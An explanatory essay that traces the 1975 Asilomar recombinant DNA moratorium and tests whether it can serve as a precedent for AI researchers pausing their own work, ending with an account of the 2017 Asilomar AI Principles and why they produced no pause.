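# The "Asilomar moment" in AI: appeals to the recombinant DNA precedent and whether the analogy holds

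## The recombinant DNA pause and the 1975 Asilomar conference

An "Asilomar moment" is a point at which the people developing a technology stop or limit their own work for safety. The phrase comes from a meeting of molecular biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Seven months earlier, a group of American scientists had asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. At Asilomar, about 150 scientists agreed to resume the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Researchers and company leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) have since cited the episode as evidence that their own field could restrain itself. The strength of that evidence depends on which experiments the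 biologists put off, on what terms they resumed, and who decided.

### The worry about a tumour virus

Cells keep their hereditary instructions in DNA, a long chain-like molecule that biologists could, by the early 1970s, cut at particular points with proteins called restriction enzymes. David Baltimore, one of the 1975 organisers, recalled in his lecture *Asilomar* (2017) that some of these enzymes leave "sticky ends". Two ends cut by the same enzyme will join even when the DNA comes from unrelated species. A biologist can therefore splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copies the toad gene as it multiplies. *E. coli* suited the work because laboratories everywhere already grew it, but it also lives in the human intestine.

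The alarm over recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to know whether the virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. If *E. coli* carrying the hybrid DNA infected a laboratory worker, genes from a tumour virus might multiply in that person's gut. The fullest account of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975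 to 1981.

Accounts differ on whether Berg planned to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he never intended to, while Fredrickson writes that the step was part of the plan and that Berg postponed it in the autumn of 1971. Either way, he could not be certain that his staff were safe, and he held off. Many of the new molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics with only rudimentary training in handling germs, and they still pipetted cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their lips.

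Berg then organised a January 1973 meeting, also at Asilomar, on the hazards of tumour viruses, but its proceedings contain nothing on recombinant DNA. Scientists took up that question in June at a Gordon Research Conference in New Hampshire, where Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone called out that biologists could now combine any DNA. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem, and the Academy turned to Berg.

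### The 1974 letter

Berg brought six colleagues together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. He later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would "tell people not to do these experiments". Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, came out at a press conference on 18 July and in *Science* on 26 July. Its eleven signatories were Berg, Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Zinder.

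Four of the eleven signatories had not been at the MIT meeting. According to one account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen threatened to write a separate letter after learning that no plasmid specialist had taken part, because he feared that the committee would single out his field. Berg invited him to sign, and Boyer, Davis and Hogness followed. Their signatures mattered because Cohen and Boyer were furthest ahead with the technique and were now asking others to hold back from experiments that they were well placed to do themselves.

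The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it. This also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
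- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

They asked only for care with a further group of experiments. Plans to link ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "should be carefully weighed", because many animal cells carry sequences in common with tumour viruses. Researchers could continue all other experiments.

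The signatories asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They also asked for an international meeting of the scientists involved early in 1975. The deferral was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or adequate ways to prevent the spread had been found. The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data existed, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen because of the deferral.

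The scientists who called for the moratorium had no power to enforce it, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) states that it was universally observed. Berg and Singer were both organisers looking back on their own work, and it would be hard to prove that no laboratory cheated, but Fredrickson's details support their claim. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, wrote a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop the type 1 experiments he had under way. The French research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its review of grants. Not all scientists who observed the moratorium agreed with it. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal bacteria, complained that the appeal was pompous, partly because a word dropped from the version in *Nature* had made it seem to ban his long-standing research.

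### The 1975 conference

Berg drew up the final invitation list. About 90 of the invited participants were American and about 60 came from 12 other countries, including five scientists from the Soviet Union. Nearly all were specialists in the research at issue. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. A few lawyers also attended. One of the four non-scientists present wrote, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their task was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish an escape.

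Three working groups reported, one each on plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from higher organisms. The plasmid group wanted an elaborate classification of experiments, which many participants disliked. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without that kind of restriction. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped to start. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, gave the meeting its most useful new momentum by arguing for biological containment, which meant using bacteria and carrier DNA weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. One group of participants stayed up that night and had designed a safer carrier on paper by morning.

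The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public, acting through government, would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained negligence, strict liability (responsibility for harm even without fault) and workers' compensation, and suggested in passing that the US secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their rules. That idea came up repeatedly during the rest of the evening. According to Fredrickson, the session made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves, and the organisers wrote through the night.

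Participants saw the draft statement on the last morning, with a noon deadline. Brenner called for a show of hands on whether to end the pause and let work proceed with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted in favour. The final vote, on the whole statement, drew more dissent. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Observers counted four or five hands against, including those of Cohen and Watson, both signatories of the 1974 letter. Anderson later said he had voted in favour only because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

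### Matching containment to risk

The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), rests on the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment used barriers such as safety cabinets, airlocks and filtered air, while biological containment used the weakened bacteria Brenner had championed and weakened vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the foreign DNA). The two could partly substitute for each other, so a laboratory using bacteria proven to be weak might need less elaborate physical barriers.

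| Level | Expected hazard | Main physical measures | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Can be assessed accurately; very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism, unlikely to be more dangerous or harder to treat | No mouth pipetting, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones allowed until safer ones arrive |
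| Moderate | Significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, cabinets for all transfers, air pressure kept below that outside | Only those with an appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones that the laboratory can confine |

The organisers then assigned experiments to containment levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only the minimal level, while joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily do so needed at least the low level. Work that linked animal viruses to bacterial plasmids, which had been deferred under the 1974 letter, could resume at the moderate level with weakened hosts and vectors. Cloning DNA from warm-blooded animals required the same precautions, because such DNA might contain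 viruses dangerous to people. Many of these experiments had to wait, since the weakened strains were still being developed in February 1975.

Some experiments remained barred: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture with recombinant DNA able to make harmful products. The organisers described every containment assignment as interim, to be raised or lowered with experience. They expected standards to be strictest at first and said many of the hazards might prove smaller than suspected.

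### What the organisers left off the agenda

These measures addressed accidents, not what people might do with the technique on purpose. Berg and Singer respond to this complaint by explaining that the organisers left out the ethical and legal implications of deliberately engineering plants, animals and humans, partly for lack of time and partly because such applications were speculative and far from imminent. That is a defensible way to use three and a half days. But *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, shows that the press had been discussing "human genetic engineering" widely before the conference.

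Biological weapons were also off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this treaty between states with the conference, which individual scientists had organised. Matthew Meselson, the person best placed to connect the two, did not attend. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme and helped bring about President Nixon's 1969 decision to abandon the American biological weapons programme. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a history of the conference's absentees, reports no sign in his papers or Berg's that he was ever considered.

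Wider social questions were raised only in an open letter that participants received on the third morning from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. It also lacked some relevant expertise. Anderson thought that hardly anyone present had handled dangerous germs, and Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, conceded that the rules would have benefited from specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic pathogen.

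### The NIH guidelines

The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted its statement as interim rules. Detailed guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and were stricter than the conference's recommendations, as NIH (1976) said. They were not law, and Congress never passed any of the bills that would have replaced them. They bound the NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 recipients, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Most companies in the young biotechnology industry complied voluntarily. As evidence grew that the hazards were small, the NIH eased the rules from January 1979 onward, and in July 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. About 80 per cent of studies used that strain, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Also in 1981, Baltimore,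 who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions taking NIH money.

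## What people mean by an "Asilomar moment" for AI

By 1981 the NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA work from its rules, but "Asilomar" had acquired a meaning that had little to do with *E. coli* experiments. One of the four non-scientists at the 1975 conference wrote for the Genetic Literacy Project that the name became shorthand for the social responsibility of science. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy as its general approach to self-regulation rather than any specific rule, and describes its reputation as "near-mythic". People who call for an Asilomar moment in AI have invoked that reputation for at least four purposes.

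### Four uses of the phrase

In its strictest use, an "Asilomar moment" means a halt to research. Hank Greely, who directed Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, defined an "Asilomar" in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. Few episodes fit this definition. Scientists almost universally denounced the cloning of human babies, but as far as Greely could recall, they never called for a formal moratorium or met to define the issues. In October 2014 the US government suspended funding for "gain of function" research, which gives viruses new abilities, but that pause was imposed by the government rather than called for by scientists. Greely used "semi-Asilomar" for a call to stop using a technology while safety research on it continues. Similarly, an AI company can keep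 training and studying a model while it delays using the model internally or releasing it to customers.

Other people mean a meeting that writes rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues for governing AI before deployment, cites the graded containment levels of 1975, under which biologists resumed their work, as proof that risky research can proceed under controls "without sacrificing scientific progress". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty against building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, cites the biologists' pause as evidence that scientists may accept a ban on some research.

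Still more loosely, the term can mean a public warning by insiders. In 2023 Quartz, a business news site, likened the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, to those of Berg's committee. However, a warning alone binds nobody, and Berg's committee had also promised to hold back.

Sometimes the phrase refers to little more than a meeting's venue. In March 2010, nearly 200 experts met at Asilomar for five days to discuss geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some people called the meeting "Asilomar 2.0", but Greely found no express call for a moratorium in its five recommendations. The organisers of the 2017 conference, which produced a list of principles for AI, also chose Asilomar for its history.

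### The 2009 panel

AI researchers had already met at Asilomar in 2009. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to separate myth from reality in public fears about AI and to consider whether research guidelines would be useful. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 19 of the 25 panellists as attending the meeting on 21 and 22 February, which followed months of discussion by email and phone.

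In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), explained that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. They also liked its association with socially responsible science and hoped to write a report as crisp as the biologists' had been. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The biologists had met during a moratorium, with a fast-moving discovery to deal with, whereas AI had made steady progress that many of its scientists found somewhat disappointing.

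The panel, whose meeting was the first in AI to invoke the 1975 Asilomar conference, had three groups. One looked at nearer problems such as privacy and malicious software that learns, and another at law and ethics. The third, on long-term outcomes, doubted that computers would start an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. It suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave.

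That mood did not last. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, chiefly because machine perception was starting to work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that the AAAI panel had mainly concluded the technology was too distant to worry about, and that the case for waiting had weakened since. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces that long-running study back to the panel.

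### Grace's case study

Katja Grace made the first detailed comparison between the 1975 Asilomar conference and AI safety in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). She was a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies risks from advanced AI. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had described to MIRI what made efforts to prepare for AI risk look unpromising, and Grace drew six such features from that conversation. If the biologists had faced the same difficulties and succeeded anyway, the AI effort might be less hopeless than it looked.

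She asked how similar the two cases were, whether the 1975 effort had succeeded, and what else people working on AI could learn from it. To answer, she interviewed Berg, Baltimore and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had not attended, and drew on published histories, above all Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy*. She warned that many of her judgements were subjective. On similarity, she found this:

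| Feature that makes success look unlikely | Recombinant DNA | Comparison with AI safety work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is new | Partly: the organisms were new, but mutants and introduced species offered some precedent | AI risk was probably newer |
| Few eminent scientists are concerned | No: leaders of the field raised the alarm, though others disagreed | A clear difference, since AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk |
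| The prediction is complicated | Yes: people relied on speculative arguments that crossed several disciplines | About the same |
| The response helps only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Hard to compare |
| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes: nobody can recall an escaped pathogen | Similar |
| Action comes fifteen years or more ahead | No: the worrying experiments were already possible | The largest difference |

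Grace's assessment of Asilomar's success was mixed. The moratorium held, the conference reached agreement, and laboratories followed the guidelines. But the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so the precautions had little or no harm to prevent. Grace asked what would have happened if the experiments had been as dangerous as people feared. The containment rules would have helped somewhat, though the weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers believed. The value of that help depends on how severe the harm would be. If organisms escaped about once a month and caused stomach aches, precautions that halved the chance of escape would prevent half of the stomach aches. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, the same precautions would only lengthen the average wait for it from one month to two.

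She then imagined that the experiments had looked much more dangerous to the scientists themselves. The scientists could have moved more experiments into stricter categories, and they did bar a few outright. But she was unsure whether they would have shut down a large part of their field, because many wanted to get on with the work and keep outside regulators away, and some believed as a moral principle that nobody should constrain science.

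Several of her lessons concern how such restraint comes about. It came mainly from informal pressure among colleagues, which also persuaded companies to follow guidelines that did not bind them. Money from the NIH, fear of lawsuits and the threat of legislation also mattered. Berg thought the journalists' presence kept the meeting from looking secretive. He and Baltimore thought that its success had depended on sticking to scientific questions, and that the format was poorly suited to disputes such as the one over stem cells.

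The most uncomfortable lesson is that scientists may be poor judges of the risks of their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose phone call to Berg had started the affair, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if they had affected his own work.

Two of Grace's contrasts with AI have weakened since 2015. Leaders of AI companies now warn about AI themselves, and the dangers they describe are more immediate than the ones she had in mind. These changes make AI look more like recombinant DNA, but they also make Pollack's admission more relevant, because a slowdown would now interrupt the work of the people judging the danger.

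### Did the 1975 conference renounce changes to the human germline?

Biologists at the conference did not agree to give up altering the human germline, that is, making changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that children would inherit, although AI researchers sometimes cite it as the moment they did. In Krimsky's account, which Grace quotes, Baltimore said at the opening that genetic engineering and weapons were off the agenda because questions so full of values and political motives would cloud the technical discussion. One working group nevertheless added a warning about military uses and recommended a treaty against them, but none of the experiments that the conference barred concerned human heredity. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who complained in 1975 that the meeting had given no explicit consideration to the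 longer-term engineering of living things, including humans.

The confusion may come from a later episode. In 2015 scientists called for a partial ban on editing the human germline with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for making precise changes to DNA. Guttinger (2017) explains in *Trust in Science* that they modelled this call on the recombinant DNA moratorium, which makes the two easy to confuse. The mistake matters for AI because, if biologists had renounced a whole application in 1975, the conference would be a precedent for companies renouncing superintelligence. In fact, they postponed certain laboratory experiments for seven months and then allowed most of them to proceed under containment.

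### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 slowdown

Appeals to the 1975 Asilomar conference multiplied after the 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (Rogers, 2023), first published in the *Los Angeles Times* that June, compared this letter with the one that preceded the 1975 conference, which Michael Rogers had covered as a journalist. He argued that in both cases a fairly specific worry quickly became a proxy for much wider political and even spiritual ones. But he noted that hundreds of private companies were doing AI research, and he expected politicians rather than researchers to write the rules.

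Rogers still found the history of genetics reassuring. Genes had proved far more complicated than anyone expected in the 1970s, so the feared powers arrived slowly, and he thought AI would need something as complicated as consciousness before it could threaten humanity. This is the weakest part of his essay, because serious accounts of AI risk concern systems indifferent to human welfare, as Eden (2016) had already pointed out in *The Singularity Controversy*, and indifference does not obviously require consciousness. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also identified private ownership as the key difference, and used the precedent to argue for "speed bumps" instead of a complete pause.

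Biologists themselves returned to the site from 23 to 26 February 2025. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, organised a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* puts the attendance at 300 people from six continents. The programme covered AI as a tool that biologists might use. In one request, some participants welcomed the discoveries AI would speed up, but warned that it could raise the risk of accidents and help people make biological weapons. In another, participants recognised that some experiments should not be done and called for "red lines". The participants issued no joint statement. Bossu, writing for a French group critical of genetic engineering, argues that this suited a rush forward driven by economic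 interests, rather than being an admission of failure. A simpler explanation is that 300 people discussing five broad themes were less likely to agree than the participants in the 1975 meeting, who had a moratorium to lift.

Several people there doubted that the original could be repeated. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, said that only "a very tiny number of people" were doing the work in 1975, so experts in a room could keep it more or less under control. The tools have since become cheap and widely available, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide.

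In October 2026, as some AI leaders proposed slowing their own work, two American public radio programmes presented the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research as a model for them. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, described slowing down as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) followed the next day. Fountain's title is slightly anachronistic, since the signatories of the 1974 letter were joining pieces of DNA long before gene editing, but the point about collective action is a good one. Berg and his colleagues announced that they would hold back and asked everyone else to join them, without making their own restraint depend on whether others agreed.

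### The argument in six premises

People who invoke the precedent seldom spell out the reasoning. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises, each true of recombinant DNA and each true of AI as well:

1. The hazard can be contained. In 1975 the feared hazard was a microbe, which airlocks and weakened strains could keep in the laboratory.
2. The actors are few and reachable. Berg's committee could appeal to most of the relevant scientists through two journals and a press conference.
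3. Waiting costs them little. The biologists gave up two types of experiment for seven months and carried on with the rest of their work.
4. Rules written by insiders are adequate and legitimate. The specialists knew the techniques, and the public, in the end, accepted their rules.
5. There is a clear condition for resuming. The 1974 letter tied the end of the deferral to better evidence or better containment, and set a date for taking stock.
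6. The restraint proved worthwhile. The research went ahead, and no epidemic followed.

People draw two conclusions from these premises and often conflate them. The first is that AI researchers should restrain themselves. The second is that their restraint would work, meaning that enough of them would stop for long enough to reduce the danger. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, because a company might have a duty not to build a dangerous system even if a rival will build it a month later. The reverse is also possible, since a field could organise a flawless pause over a danger that does not exist. Critics of the 1974 letter think this is roughly what happened.

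The precedent supports the second conclusion more than the first. Whether AI companies ought to hold back depends mostly on how dangerous their systems are, and no fact about *E. coli* bears on that. Whether competitors can hold back together is a question about people, so a past success counts as evidence. The premises about containment, numbers, cost and a condition for resuming therefore matter most for predicting whether a pause would work. The sixth premise bears mainly on whether a pause is desirable, and the fourth bears on both questions because rules can be effective without being legitimate.

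### How to test it

An argument from analogy infers that one case will turn out like another because the two are similar. The Asilomar analogy therefore depends on whether AI shares the features that made the recombinant DNA moratorium hold. Both fields had open letters and meetings on the same stretch of the Californian coast, but those similarities don't make a moratorium hold. Nor would a moratorium on AI fail just because the field works with computers instead of bacteria.

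Guttinger applied this test to the ban on germline editing. He first asked why the recombinant DNA ban had succeeded, and credited a specific two-step containment strategy. He could then judge whether a ban modelled on it could deliver what its supporters promised. The order matters because a feature that looked central at the time, such as the vote on the last morning, may have had little to do with why laboratories complied.

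It is rarely possible to tell from one case what caused its outcome. The 1974 moratorium took place in a small field that relied heavily on a few public funders and had little commercial money at stake, and by the end lawyers were warning of lawsuits. We can't observe what would have happened without one of these conditions. Grace called her study a single data point, and Greely thought that a couple of examples were too few for any conclusion about whether the process is effective. The participants' opinions about what mattered are useful, but the participants have an interest in how the story is told.

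The analogy can also hold when AI lacks a feature of the Asilomar case, if something else serves the same purpose. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it funded the research, and the big AI companies have no comparable funder. But Russell thought in 2014 that advanced AI would be much easier to police than engineered biology, since nearly anyone could splice genes into bacteria in a rudimentary laboratory, while a superintelligent system would take significant infrastructure and expertise to build. If he was right, control over that infrastructure might provide some of the enforcement power over AI that control over grants provided over molecular biology.

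## Why the 2017 Asilomar AI conference produced principles and no pause

When biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, a moratorium was in force and they had to decide what could replace it. The AI researchers who met there in 2017 had not paused any work, and the 23 principles they produced did not oblige anyone to pause.

### The meeting

The Future of Life Institute held the conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", from 5 to 8 January 2017 as a sequel to its meeting in Puerto Rico two years earlier. The programme began with a two-day workshop for researchers funded by the institute, including Katja Grace (Conn, 2017). The scientific committee included Stuart Russell and the chairs of the 2009 panel, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the sponsors.

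The Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director attended, counted 150 participants. The academics included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, along with lawyers and economists. Companies sent senior people, including Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of the Chinese firm Baidu, and staff from IBM, Apple and Microsoft. Demis Hassabis came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI. Hassabis now runs DeepMind, Altman runs OpenAI, and Amodei runs another AI company, Anthropic.

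Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blog post by a guest at the event, describes it as partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. In one well-received talk about breaking the taboo on the subject, the speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his interest in it from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest. Sessions on jobs and law surrounded a single afternoon on superintelligence, so researchers who doubted that superintelligence was a real prospect could attend without embarrassment. The blogger thought this had worked very well, making everyone believe that everyone agreed on the value of safety research, whether or not they did.

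### Drafting the principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew on published reports about the opportunities and dangers of AI to compile a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlap, then surveyed the invitees and revised it heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed each principle, proposed new ones and in several cases produced rival versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

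Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who took part, told the institute that he signed because the list consolidated earlier ones from Stanford, the White House and the engineering body IEEE. He calls it "something like a meta-analysis" in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017). The Slate Star Codex blogger wrote that the principles were mostly "generic platitudes" and that he watched "a bunch of geniuses" debate them at lunch. Some guests rolled their eyes, while others, by his girlfriend's account, nearly came to blows.

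The 23 principles fall into three groups:

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research issues (1–5) | Research goal; research funding; science-policy link; research culture; race avoidance |
| Ethics and values (6–18) | Safety; failure transparency; judicial transparency; responsibility; value alignment; human values; personal privacy; liberty and privacy; shared benefit; shared prosperity; human control; non-subversion; AI arms race |
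| Longer-term issues (19–23) | Capability caution; importance; risks; recursive self-improvement; common good |

The institute published the list as an open letter. More than 1,500 people had signed it by 31 January, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The technology news site Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300 endorsers, 880 of whom worked on robotics or AI. The letter's page, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), now shows 5,720 signatures. The signatories include Altman, Musk and Hassabis (The Verge Today, 2026).

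### What the principles would forbid

A restriction describes prohibited conduct precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether someone had broken it. The 1974 letter contained two such restrictions. For example, a laboratory that joined tumour-virus DNA to a plasmid would have broken the deferral, whatever its intentions. A principle states what people should consider but lets them decide how much weight to give it. The distinction is not always sharp, because a principle can rule out extreme cases. However, the four of the 23 Asilomar principles that come closest to the concerns behind a pause each rule out very little.

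The Race Avoidance principle reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A team can cut corners only on a standard that exists, and Gizmodo pointed out that AI had no formal ones. A company could train the largest model it could afford, as fast as possible and in secret, without clearly breaching the principle. Perhaps a company that refused even to discuss safety with its rivals would fail to "cooperate", but nobody defined what would count as refusal.

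For *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about the principle. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, expected it to be difficult to police unless people accepted it. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called cutting corners on safety selfish, since racing at the expense of safety is worthwhile only if the benefits go disproportionately to the racer. His explanation leaves out well-meaning companies, which can conclude that winning the race is the safest thing they can do if they believe their rivals are more careless.

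In the Capability Caution principle, the signatories agreed that, since there was no consensus, they should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The principle concerns beliefs, and at most it rules out safety plans that assume AI will stay weak. In Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017), researchers support it for opposite reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted safety researchers to assume the worst case, as cryptographers do, and prepare for maximally capable AI. Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported it because he didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Both could support the principle because it didn't require either of them to do anything in particular.

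The Risks principle requires that the risks of AI, especially catastrophic ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Lin objected, in Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), that nobody has the numbers needed to calculate it. He imagined a global catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent, or one in 100 million. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll would be 75 deaths, which might justify a modest programme. Someone who put the probability at 10 per cent would get 750 million deaths, and someone who also counted future generations could get a figure large enough to outweigh every other concern. Depending on the estimate, the same principle could require a small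 safety team or a complete halt.

Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found this principle too vague. He thought attention should be proportional to how much good it would do, since some large risks leave little to work on. He also noticed two claims missing from it: that people should avoid actions with an appreciable existential risk whenever possible, and that the default methods for building superhuman AI carry such a risk. Together, they would be an argument against building such systems by those methods. But when Soares drafted a version with "more teeth", he called for "extraordinary care" and trust between research groups, and he too did not forbid any particular work.

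Under the principle on recursive self-improvement, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves repeatedly, so that their quality or number could grow rapidly, "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This is the closest the list comes to a restriction, because it singles out a kind of system and would forbid building one with no controls. But the signatories did not describe the measures or choose anyone to judge whether they were strict enough. The biologists' high containment level, by contrast, listed physical measures that an inspector could check. Because the principle applies to systems "designed" to improve or copy themselves, it might not cover a company that uses ordinary models to speed up its own research without setting out to build a self-improving system.

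The participants also had not settled whether self-improvement would happen. A panel at the workshop debated whether to expect a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. The Future of Life Institute later published articles on about a dozen of the principles, but judging by the titles in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, none dealt with the one on self-improvement.

### Why no pause resulted

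The simplest explanation, which the record supports well, is that the organisers never wanted a pause. Their stated purpose was to discern "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". The preamble to the principles looks forward to AI's "continued development". No session in the programme was about stopping research, and the Slate Star Codex account mentions no proposal to stop any. The conference discouraged guests from reporting who said what, so someone may have raised the idea in private. This explanation leaves open why people who took catastrophic risks seriously did not aim for more.

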